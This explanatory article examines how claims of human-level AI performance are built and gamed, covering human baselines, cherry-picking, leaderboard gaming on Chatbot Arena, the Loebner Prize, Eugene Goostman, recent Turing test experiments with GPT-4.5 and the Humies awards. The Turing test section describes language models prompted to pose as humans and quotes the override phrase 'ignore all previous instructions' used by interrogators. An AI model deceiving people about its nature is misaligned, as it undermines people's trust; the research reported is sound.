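# How human-level machine performance has been defined and gamed, from the Turing test to AI safety thresholds

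## What a claim of human-level performance consists of

Researchers have compared machines with people for as long as artificial intelligence (AI) has existed as a field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Chess matches against champions followed, then prizes for machine-made designs, trials of transcription software against professional transcribers, and school and professional exams written for people. More recently, companies have written milestones of human-level ability into contracts, and AI developers have adopted safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Some of these policies describe that level by reference to human experts.

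To claim human-level performance is to say that a machine performs a task, or a range of tasks, at least as well as some specified people. The evidence usually consists of a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) and a human baseline (the measured performance of particular people on the same items). Kulveit, Leech and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026) that machine-learning researchers conventionally regard a problem as solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses that baseline.

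### Six choices behind the claim

Anyone who claims human-level performance has to choose six things, whether or not they state them: the tasks, the people the machine is compared with, the conditions under which each side works, the statistic that summarizes the results, the pass mark, and the judge who decides what counts as a good answer.

Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 words right on a dictated English spelling test. Whether that score counts as human-level depends heavily on which people the program is compared with.

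| Comparison group | Average score | Is the program at "human level"? |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (first-year learners of English) | 35 | Yes |
| Average adult native speakers | 65 | Yes |
| Professional proofreaders | 90 | No |
| The best speller in the world | 99 | No |

Every row uses the same words, scoring and program. A company could cite the second row to announce human-level spelling, a critic could cite the third to deny it, and both would be using correct numbers.

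In practice the comparison group is often whoever was easy to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, mention graduate students, collaborators and online workers, and they blame the choice of people, together with the choice of tasks, for some of the contradictory headlines about AI and human ability. Their remedy is to grade each test item by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly, on the scale L = −log_B(*p*). If the base B is 10, an item that one person in a hundred can answer sits at level 2, and one that only one in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. Nobody has tested the world's population, however. The researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that did take the tests, and although they report low errors where they could check the method against known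 subgroups, the scale depends on that extrapolation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) settles for something more modest, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. (Definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by human percentile contain the same choice.)

Test conditions alone can decide whether people or machines score higher. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models were given only the test items. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the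 people had faced. Other differences favour the machine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a program, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without getting tired.

The usual statistic is a mean over many tasks, so a machine can have a higher mean than people while losing to them on most tasks. If it beats people by 30 points on one task and loses by 5 points on each of four others, its average is still 2 points higher. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked ten public leaderboards for weaknesses of this kind. These leaderboards compare AI models with one another rather than with people, but the arithmetic is the same. For each pair of leading models, Oh tested whether the one with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, and whether the order would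 stay the same if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests. On a well-known exam covering 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims to first place are concentrated.

The pass mark may be the human average, the best human score, a fixed number, or first place among the machines. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, relays the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's advice that prize organisers should set an absolute standard, so that an entrant cannot win just by being the best of a weak field, and set it high enough that reaching it indicates human-level ability. A speech recogniser may score within a few percentage points of people and still be unable to understand speech in arbitrary contexts.

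An answer key is an unreliable judge when it rests on somebody's opinion. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks and put them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official key 69.7% of the time. When the task was to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly less than guessing would achieve. The key marks "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A machine that had learned the quirks of this key could comfortably beat the human average without it being clear what the machine was better at. The researchers deliberately chose subjects such as morality, humour and social judgement, so the 69.7% figure does not carry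 over to mathematics.

Many published comparisons handle these choices badly. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found pervasive faults in the human baselines used in AI evaluations: small samples or samples of convenience, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Omitting the uncertainty is especially misleading when the sample is small. If ten people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so a machine's four-point lead is weak evidence that it outperforms people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a separate review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16.0% of them included any statistical testing. Reporting standards are starting to become stricter. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical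 and biological risk, developers should report how many people formed the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, or explain why they used no human baseline.

### Cherry-picking, gaming and Goodhart's law

Cherry-picking means choosing tasks, trials, comparison groups or statistics after the fact because they favour the desired conclusion. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements, demonstrates this deliberately. The paper takes a standard method of comparing two sequences and damages it by discarding the first quarter of each. The damaged method does worse than the original over the whole archive, but beats it on all twenty datasets in a hand-picked subset. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether a researcher chose such a subset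 before or after seeing the results.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom researchers gain by choosing their datasets. They ran thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets and compared the results for every possible selection of datasets. With four datasets, a typical number in the field, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. They also count an unlucky random selection as cherry-picking, which stretches the term, though such a selection misleads readers just as much.

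Gaming means meeting the letter of a criterion without having the ability it was meant to detect. Here it involves changing the system itself or the version that enters the test, and it need not involve fraud. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. Raising this data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same sort of conversations, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena, which runs the website, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about scores on the live site. That objection is fair about the live site, but the experiment still shows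 that training can raise a test score much more than it improves other abilities.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this happens. A measure always differs somewhat from the goal, so selecting the highest scores also selects errors. The relation between the two may change at extreme values. They may be correlated without one causing the other, in which case raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Or people may deliberately exploit the measure, which is gaming. A measure can therefore fail as a target even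 when nobody tries to cheat. Cherry-picking doesn't require a target, since a lone researcher can do it with a test that no one has tried to optimise for.

### The arithmetic of "at least one of"

Some criteria let claimants choose which standard to meet, since success on any one item from a list is enough. John Koza's criteria for "human-competitive" results in evolutionary computation, where programs improve designs by variation and selection, work this way.

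Suppose a system has a 40% chance of beating people on each of ten independent tests. The chance that it loses all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so it has about a 99.4% chance of winning at least one. It has a 17% chance of winning six or more, and roughly one chance in 9,500 of winning all ten. In general, if the chance of winning each test is *p*, the probability of at least one win in *k* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even for a system with a 10% chance on each test, this probability reaches 65% after ten tests.

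Real tests are seldom independent, since a system that does well on one reading test tends to do well on the next. This lowers the chance of at least one win, down to 40% in the extreme case where all ten tests always come out the same way. Over most of that range, though, a system that usually loses would still be expected to win at least once, so a single win, though real, means little until one knows how many tests the system took. An organiser who wants to keep an "at least one of ten" rule but pass a weak system no more than 5% of the time must make the tests hard enough that such a system has only about a 0.5% chance on each.

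### Many attempts, one published score

Developers can pick their best result from repeated attempts at one test, just as they can from single attempts at many. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each AI model using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates strength from the results of paired contests. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They traced 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google.

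Submitting several versions of a model and keeping the highest score inflates the result because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. The highest of N scores will on average exceed the score of a single submission, even when all N versions are equally good. To check this on the real site, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

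The size of the effect is disputed. The paper's simulation gives inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures reflect an arbitrarily chosen spread, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to every developer, and that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error.

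Chance variation explains the effect but does not remove it, because a developer who keeps the best of many scores benefits from that variation. New votes will correct for luck, but not for the developer's choice of the version that best suits the site's voters. LMArena regards helping developers make that choice as a useful service. Neither party is disinterested, since most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They asked the site to publish every score and not let developers withdraw any. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Meta apparently selected versions for other benchmarks too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama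 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

### Performance and competence

Even when nobody has gamed a test, the score records only what a system did on one occasion. Cognitive scientists call this performance and distinguish it from competence, the underlying capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb.

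Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the idea to machines, drawing on studies of infants and apes. Babies drop their toys, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity, because they stare longer at a puppet stage when an object on it floats without support. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He still failed to acquire its grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing competence because signing does not require a vocal tract. Firestone recommends treating machines the same way, by imposing human limits on the machine, imposing the machine's limits on people, or adapting the task to each.

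Both success and failure on a test can mislead. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who cheats in an examination with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They argue that researchers remember the first student when they study language models and forget the second, so they discount a model's successes but take its failures at face value. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out more intermediate reasoning. The two also argue that an unfamiliar method does not prove incompetence. A machine that had memorised a giant table of sums could not add, but one that had learned a general procedure could, even if no human adds that way. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors and doubts.

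The human baseline also depends on the conditions under which people are tested. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, warns that its averages describe what a paid online worker will typically do at a given rate of pay, and that different incentives or time limits might have produced different results.

Which error matters more depends on how the claim is used. A prize committee mainly has to worry about performance without competence, since it may reward a trick. Competence without performance is the more serious problem for a developer testing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, because the model may be able to do things the test failed to bring out. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation", and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

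## The Turing test, from the Loebner Prize to 2026

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, knows that one of them is a machine, and has to pick out the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing, choosing correctly about half the time.

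Later in the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A machine that only just met this prediction would win 30% of its games, well short of the 50% it would win if interrogators were guessing. Turing was predicting progress by about 2000, when he thought computers would still fail his test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that in a 1952 BBC discussion he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He never fixed the number of interrogators, and said little about who they should be, except that they should not be experts on machines.

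### The first Loebner contest

The first public contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded an annual prize and reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. Shieber, who served as a referee, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers used a newspaper job advertisement to find ten judges and four human participants, none with special expertise in computer science. Six programs entered. Equipment failures eliminated two of the four human participants and delayed the start by almost two hours. The organisers then cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven to meet the reporters' deadlines.

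The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Each terminal had one topic, such as dry martinis or second-grade school subjects, and the judges had to keep to it. The rules also forbade them to use "trickery or guile". Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human-like and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

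On average the judges ranked the two people highest. The best program, Joseph Weintraub's, won $1,500 with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one because she knew too much about him. The scoring slightly favoured the programs. The organisers had told the judges that people were operating at least two terminals, and after the equipment failures the number was exactly two, so any judge who took a person for a machine also had to take a program for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

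Shieber's main complaint was that the rules kept judges from using methods that could expose a program. When he asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The ban on trickery ruled out both. The topic, whimsical conversation, also protected the program because it allows irrelevant answers, so hardly any answer could be wrong.

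Shieber named this strategy "parry's finesse", after PARRY, Kenneth Colby's program imitating a patient with paranoia. In an experiment published in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart, probably because people with paranoia also ignore questions and change the subject. Joseph Weizenbaum mocked the result with a program modelled on a patient who never responds, which needed only a typewriter. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that plays a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions, and he sat on the 1991 prize committee. Most programs entered that year used ELIZA's methods.

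Restricting the topic also undermined the purpose of the test, since Turing had chosen conversation for its ability to cover almost any subject. The referees also could not agree on what a restriction meant. At a meeting about the rules, they debated whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was a question about Washington.

Shieber's last objection was to the prize itself. He contrasted two prizes for human-powered flight, one real and one imaginary. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977 without any new basic science. The imaginary prize, founded in 1492, goes to the highest human-powered flight of the year. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, and since nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, later entrants build bigger springs. Shieber wanted a committee to reward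 important discoveries instead, like the Nobel prizes. Meanwhile Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test", and stopped only when the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, threatened to sue.

### Winning by evasion

In 1995 the contest dropped its restrictions on topics and trick questions, and the judges, mostly computer journalists, took full advantage. Hutchens (1997) reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that the programs did considerably worse than before. The best of them still won a prize, however, so the contest still rewarded evasion. Thomas Whalen's program posed as a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so couldn't be expected to discuss books, newspapers or evening television. Another contestant made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. Weintraub won again. Whalen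 attributed his loss to his refusal to answer with non sequiturs, which the judges tolerated better than "I don't know".

Jason Hutchens won the 1996 Loebner Prize with HeX, a program he had given himself one month, February 1996, to build. He reasoned that if a month's work could beat entrants with years of work behind them, something had to be wrong with the contest. He studied transcripts of earlier contests and found that the surest sign of a machine was that it repeated itself word for word, so HeX never used the same stored reply twice. HeX first looked for a prepared answer. If it found none, it checked for common traps such as sums and nonsense words, for which it had jokes ready. Failing that, it produced semi-random text containing some of the judge's own words, or used one of hundreds of templates to turn the judge's sentence into an evasive remark. As a last resort, it accused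 the judge of bad grammar. Because judges could watch each message appear letter by letter, Hutchens also had to make HeX imitate human typing speed, pauses and errors.

### Eugene Goostman

By 2012 contest organisers were treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. A judge at that year's event at Bletchley Park wrote in Gizmodo's *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test* that the aim was to see whether a machine could finally fool judges 30% of the time. The organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* gives the chatbot Eugene Goostman's scores as 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012.

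On 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. The University of Reading announced in a press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. It defined passing as fooling judges more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language. Vladimir Veselov, one of its developers, said the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

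The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken Turing's 30% prediction for a criterion. Bennie Mols, one of the 30 judges, also gave 30% as Turing's standard in a report for Communications of the ACM, a leading magazine for computing professionals.

Shieber made the same objection in a blog post, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), and added that the conversations were far too short. The five minutes covered two chats at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and another judge estimated that this left time for four or five exchanges with each. The post also quotes a conversation between Goostman and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the chatbot did not pick either. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4"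 legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant.

In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to using a percentage at all, citing Turing's remark that a statistical survey would be an absurd way to settle the question. But Turing was ridiculing the idea of polling the public on what "think" means. A few pages later, he himself suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right.

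Even as a test of the 30% rule, the result was weak. If Goostman had fooled nine of the 30 judges instead of ten, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. A program that fools 25% of judges in the long run, Goostman's score in 2008, would fool at least ten out of 30 about one time in five. The organisers also counted generously. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah define a fooled interrogator as one who "could not say for certain" which was the machine, so an undecided judge counts in the machine's favour.

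### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In March 2025, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen released the first careful evidence that a machine had passed the test by Turing's own standard. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) appeared in a journal in May 2026, with an added replication. They preregistered their experiments, putting their hypotheses on public record before collecting the data. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

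The machines were ELIZA and three large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The researchers told each language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included some recent news and the instructions given to the human participants. In some games, the researchers also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then tested their choice in new games, so the final scores are not inflated by the luck involved in picking the best of several results.

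| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Both models with a persona passed in both groups, and interrogators chose one of them, GPT-4.5, significantly more often than the real person. But a machine can meet this criterion merely because the experiment is too small or the interrogators too careless to show a difference. ELIZA's low score rules out that everyone was guessing, but sample size still matters. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed among the Prolific workers with 42% of 76 games, but would have clearly failed with the same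 win rate over 300 games. It did fail among the students, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

ELIZA's score also makes the 2014 announcement less impressive. The 1960s program won 27% of its five-minute games against one group of interrogators, close to the 30% in Turing's forecast, and Shieber had remarked that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled that forecast.

Shieber's complaint about time could be made against Jones and Bergen's five-minute split-screen test, in which the typical conversation was only eight messages long. They therefore repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, each fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Again, both language models passed, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses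 was only marginally significant. The longer version did not include the students, who had been harder to fool.

### What the pass shows

Turing's rules allow the machine to adopt a persona. In his paper, he assumed that its best strategy would be to answer as a person naturally would, and one of his sample answers, given after a 30-second pause, is a sum that is off by 100. He said on the BBC that the machine was allowed "all sorts of tricks", which Proudfoot thinks would even include pretending to be a foreigner with a poor grasp of local culture. Jones and Bergen add that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially by identifying itself as a machine.

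The researchers deserve some of the credit for GPT-4.5's performance because they told it to play a young introvert. It did so convincingly but did not work out for itself that it should. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The researchers did not coach the human witnesses in the same way, and they concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if also told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

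A persona that excuses ignorance is most useful when the judge meets one witness at a time and says "human" or "machine". Suppose lenient judges call 95% of people and 60% of programs human. A journalist could then report that the program convinced most of the judges. But if the same judges saw a person and the program side by side, and guessed whenever both made the same impression, they would pick the program as the human only about a third of the time. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that without some sort of forced choice, entrants could game the test. He quotes a version from Turing's 1952 broadcast in which a jury judges one witness at a time but sometimes gets a real man, so that it can't just answer "machine" every time.

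Goostman, too, was compared with a person in every session. It "passed" because the threshold was 30%. It lost two out of three direct comparisons, which would have been a failure at 50%. Direct comparison also doesn't help much if the person has the same excuse as the machine. PARRY held its own against real patients because they were evasive too.

A machine can exploit interrogators' expectations even in a forced choice. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. GPT-4.5's 73% score is a sign that interrogators could tell the humans and the machine apart but mislabelled them, since the score would have been near 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would not split the votes evenly either. They think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

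That idea no longer has much to do with intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Verdicts based on a witness not knowing something were among the more accurate. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen says in the UC San Diego article. The pass is therefore good evidence that these models could stand in for a stranger in a short online chat, and much weaker evidence that they matched people at anything else.

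It also does not show how they would fare against more determined interrogators. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. The 1991 rules would have forbidden both methods. Jones and Bergen suggest further experiments with expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts, practice with feedback, and conversations of an hour or more. Some wagers on AGI already depend on long adversarial tests of this kind.

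## The "human-competitive" awards in evolutionary computation

A Turing test measures how people react to a machine's conversation. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary computation began to make a different kind of claim, that the circuits, controllers and other things their programs designed were as good as those designed by human engineers and scientists.

Evolutionary computation imitates natural selection. The computer starts with a population of random candidate solutions and scores each on how well it solves the problem. It copies the better ones with random changes (mutation), splices parts of one into another (crossover), and repeats this for many generations. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves computer programs, some of which are instructions for building an object. John Koza of Stanford University has written a series of books on the method since 1992. In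 *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) points out that in 1948 Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three routes to machine intelligence.

### Koza's eight criteria

Koza complained that AI researchers often demonstrated their methods on "contrived toy problems" of little interest to anyone outside their own specialism. In response, he listed eight criteria on the web page *Definition of “Human-Competitive”* (2003). An automatically created result is "human-competitive" if it meets at least one. The last column of the table shows how many of the 42 prizewinners from 2004 to 2013 met each criterion, according to *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014).

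| Criterion | What the result must do | Winners (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reproduce a patented invention, improve on one, or qualify for a patent today | 10 |
| B | Equal or beat a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science | 20 |
| C | Equal or beat a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised expert panel | 8 |
| D | Be publishable as new science, regardless of its mechanical origin | 29 |
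| E | Equal or beat the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress | 25 |
| F | Equal or beat a result that counted as an achievement in its field when first discovered | 25 |
| G | Solve a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field | 26 |
| H | Win, or hold its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs written by people | 9 |

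The list is based on what Koza called an arm's-length standard. A result must have merit for people who don't care how it was produced, such as a patent examiner or an antenna engineer. It doesn't qualify merely because researchers trying to build intelligent machines find it "interesting".

The annual awards based on these criteria, known as the Humies, define the standard slightly differently. Their call for entries excludes yardsticks based on the opinion of the author, the author's own institution or the author's close associates. Koza's original definition requires independence from the whole research field, so a stranger who reviews papers for an evolutionary computation conference would be independent enough under the call's rules but not under Koza's definition.

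Koza also wanted two things that are not among the eight criteria. First, human-competitive results should come routinely, without a new research project for each problem. Koza (2008) writes in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* that genetic programming "now routinely delivers" them in automated design. Second, the system should have a high "A/I ratio", meaning that it delivers a lot of artificial intelligence relative to the human intelligence people put into it. Neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can calculate the ratio, but it does address a real worry that engineers may do most of the work themselves and credit the program.

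Kannappan and colleagues think a high ratio is the wrong goal, because a researcher can raise it by withholding useful expert knowledge from the program. They prefer a formula from Moshe Sipper, one of the co-authors:

A − I ≥ M_ε

Here M_ε is a "meaningful epsilon", the smallest improvement that matters. Designers may put in as much knowledge as they like, provided the machine adds something worthwhile. The addition may be small in absolute terms, such as fitting 1–2% more transistors on a chip. Subtracting intelligence is no easier than dividing it, but with something like a chip one can at least compare the machine's design with the best earlier one.

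### How the judges choose

The Humies began in 2004 at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO), the field's main annual meeting. Entrants submit published work, which under the current rules must have passed peer review. On the entry form they list the criteria they claim to meet, and argue why the work meets them and why it is the "best" entry. The judges, specialists in the field, draw up a shortlist. Each finalist then has ten minutes, live or on video, to argue the same two points. Under the rules, describing the work itself is "decidedly secondary", since the judges will already have read the paper. The prizes total $10,000, usually with $5,000 for gold.

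The judges reject some claims. In 2004, they accepted six of the 11 entries as human-competitive. The other five received small prizes, but the Humies results table marks each "Not Human-Competitive". One of these five, *Discovery of Human-Competitive Image Texture Feature Programs Using Genetic programming*, by Brian Lam of RMIT University, won a $200 merit prize.

However, the panel is not independent of the field, and in a small field it can be hard to keep judges independent of the entrants. Koza was one of the five judges in 2004 and co-wrote one of that year's silver-winning entries. The current rules tell judges to recuse themselves if they are closely associated with a finalist, for example as a collaborator or academic adviser. The organisers also post every entry permanently, including losing ones, so outsiders can read what each entrant claimed.

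### The NASA antenna

One of the two gold prizes in 2004 went to an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, a group of three satellites, each about half a metre across. The antenna had to fit into a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, and to send and receive well over a broad range of directions at two frequencies. NASA had hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design it by conventional methods. A team including Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden worked separately on the same problem, using evolutionary computation.

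In the team's branching version, each candidate was a small program with two kinds of command, one to add a piece of wire and one to turn. Running the program produced one arm of the antenna, and the software added three rotated copies to complete the antenna. A simulator then estimated the antenna's performance. To allow for imprecise manufacturing, the software tested each design several times with slightly altered angles and wire thicknesses, and counted only the worst score. The winning design looks like a bent paper clip, and the team thought an expert would have been unlikely to draw it.

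On the entry form, Lohn, Hornby and Linden claimed criteria D (publishable), E (as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem) and G (indisputable difficulty). For D, they cited a workshop on genetic programming and a symposium of antenna engineers. Only the symposium does much to support the claim under Koza's original standard, because the workshop belonged to the field whose opinion was not supposed to count. For both E and G, they argued only that the contractor's antenna had failed to meet the mission's requirements and theirs had met them.

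That argument leaves out a second, "desired" specification that NASA had also issued, described in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003). It called for a stronger signal at low angles above the horizon. The mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna closer to this second specification, so the contractor designed one, and they found it acceptable even though it did not strictly meet the first. The evolutionary team had aimed only at the first specification. The two antennas were therefore built for different targets, and the evolved one did better on the target its team had chosen.

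The claim to E is also weak because a specification written for one mission is hardly a long-standing problem with a series of ever better human solutions, and the form mentions only one human design. The abstract on the same form more modestly describes the two antennas as "comparable in performance". Criterion E accepts ties, so that would have been enough if the problem had qualified.

The better evidence came after the prize. While the antenna was being tested for space flight, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, and the design was no longer suitable. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the team changed its software and had a new antenna designed and prototyped within a month. They estimate that the original antenna had taken about three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency and two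 of the contractor's reached 38%. The new design flew in March 2006, and *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes it as the first evolved hardware in space. The quick redesign is also some evidence of the routineness Koza wanted, although engineers, not the program, decided to replace the four-armed shape with a single arm.

The team chose its first design as the best of "numerous runs" and didn't measure how often a run succeeded. That was fine for NASA's purposes, because a space mission needs only one good antenna. The missing success rate would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the method would work on the next antenna.

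### Which criteria the winners met

The 42 winners met a total of 152 criteria, an average of 3.6 each. Three of the eight criteria depend largely on outsiders' verdicts: patents (A), expert archives (C) and competitions (H). These account for only 27 of the 152. The three most open to argument are publishability (D), past achievements (F) and indisputable difficulty (G), which account for 80. B and E fall somewhere in between, since one can often measure whether a new result beats an old one, but the entrant chooses which old result to compare against. The division is imperfect, because an entrant can claim under A that a result "would qualify" for a patent without asking a patent office.

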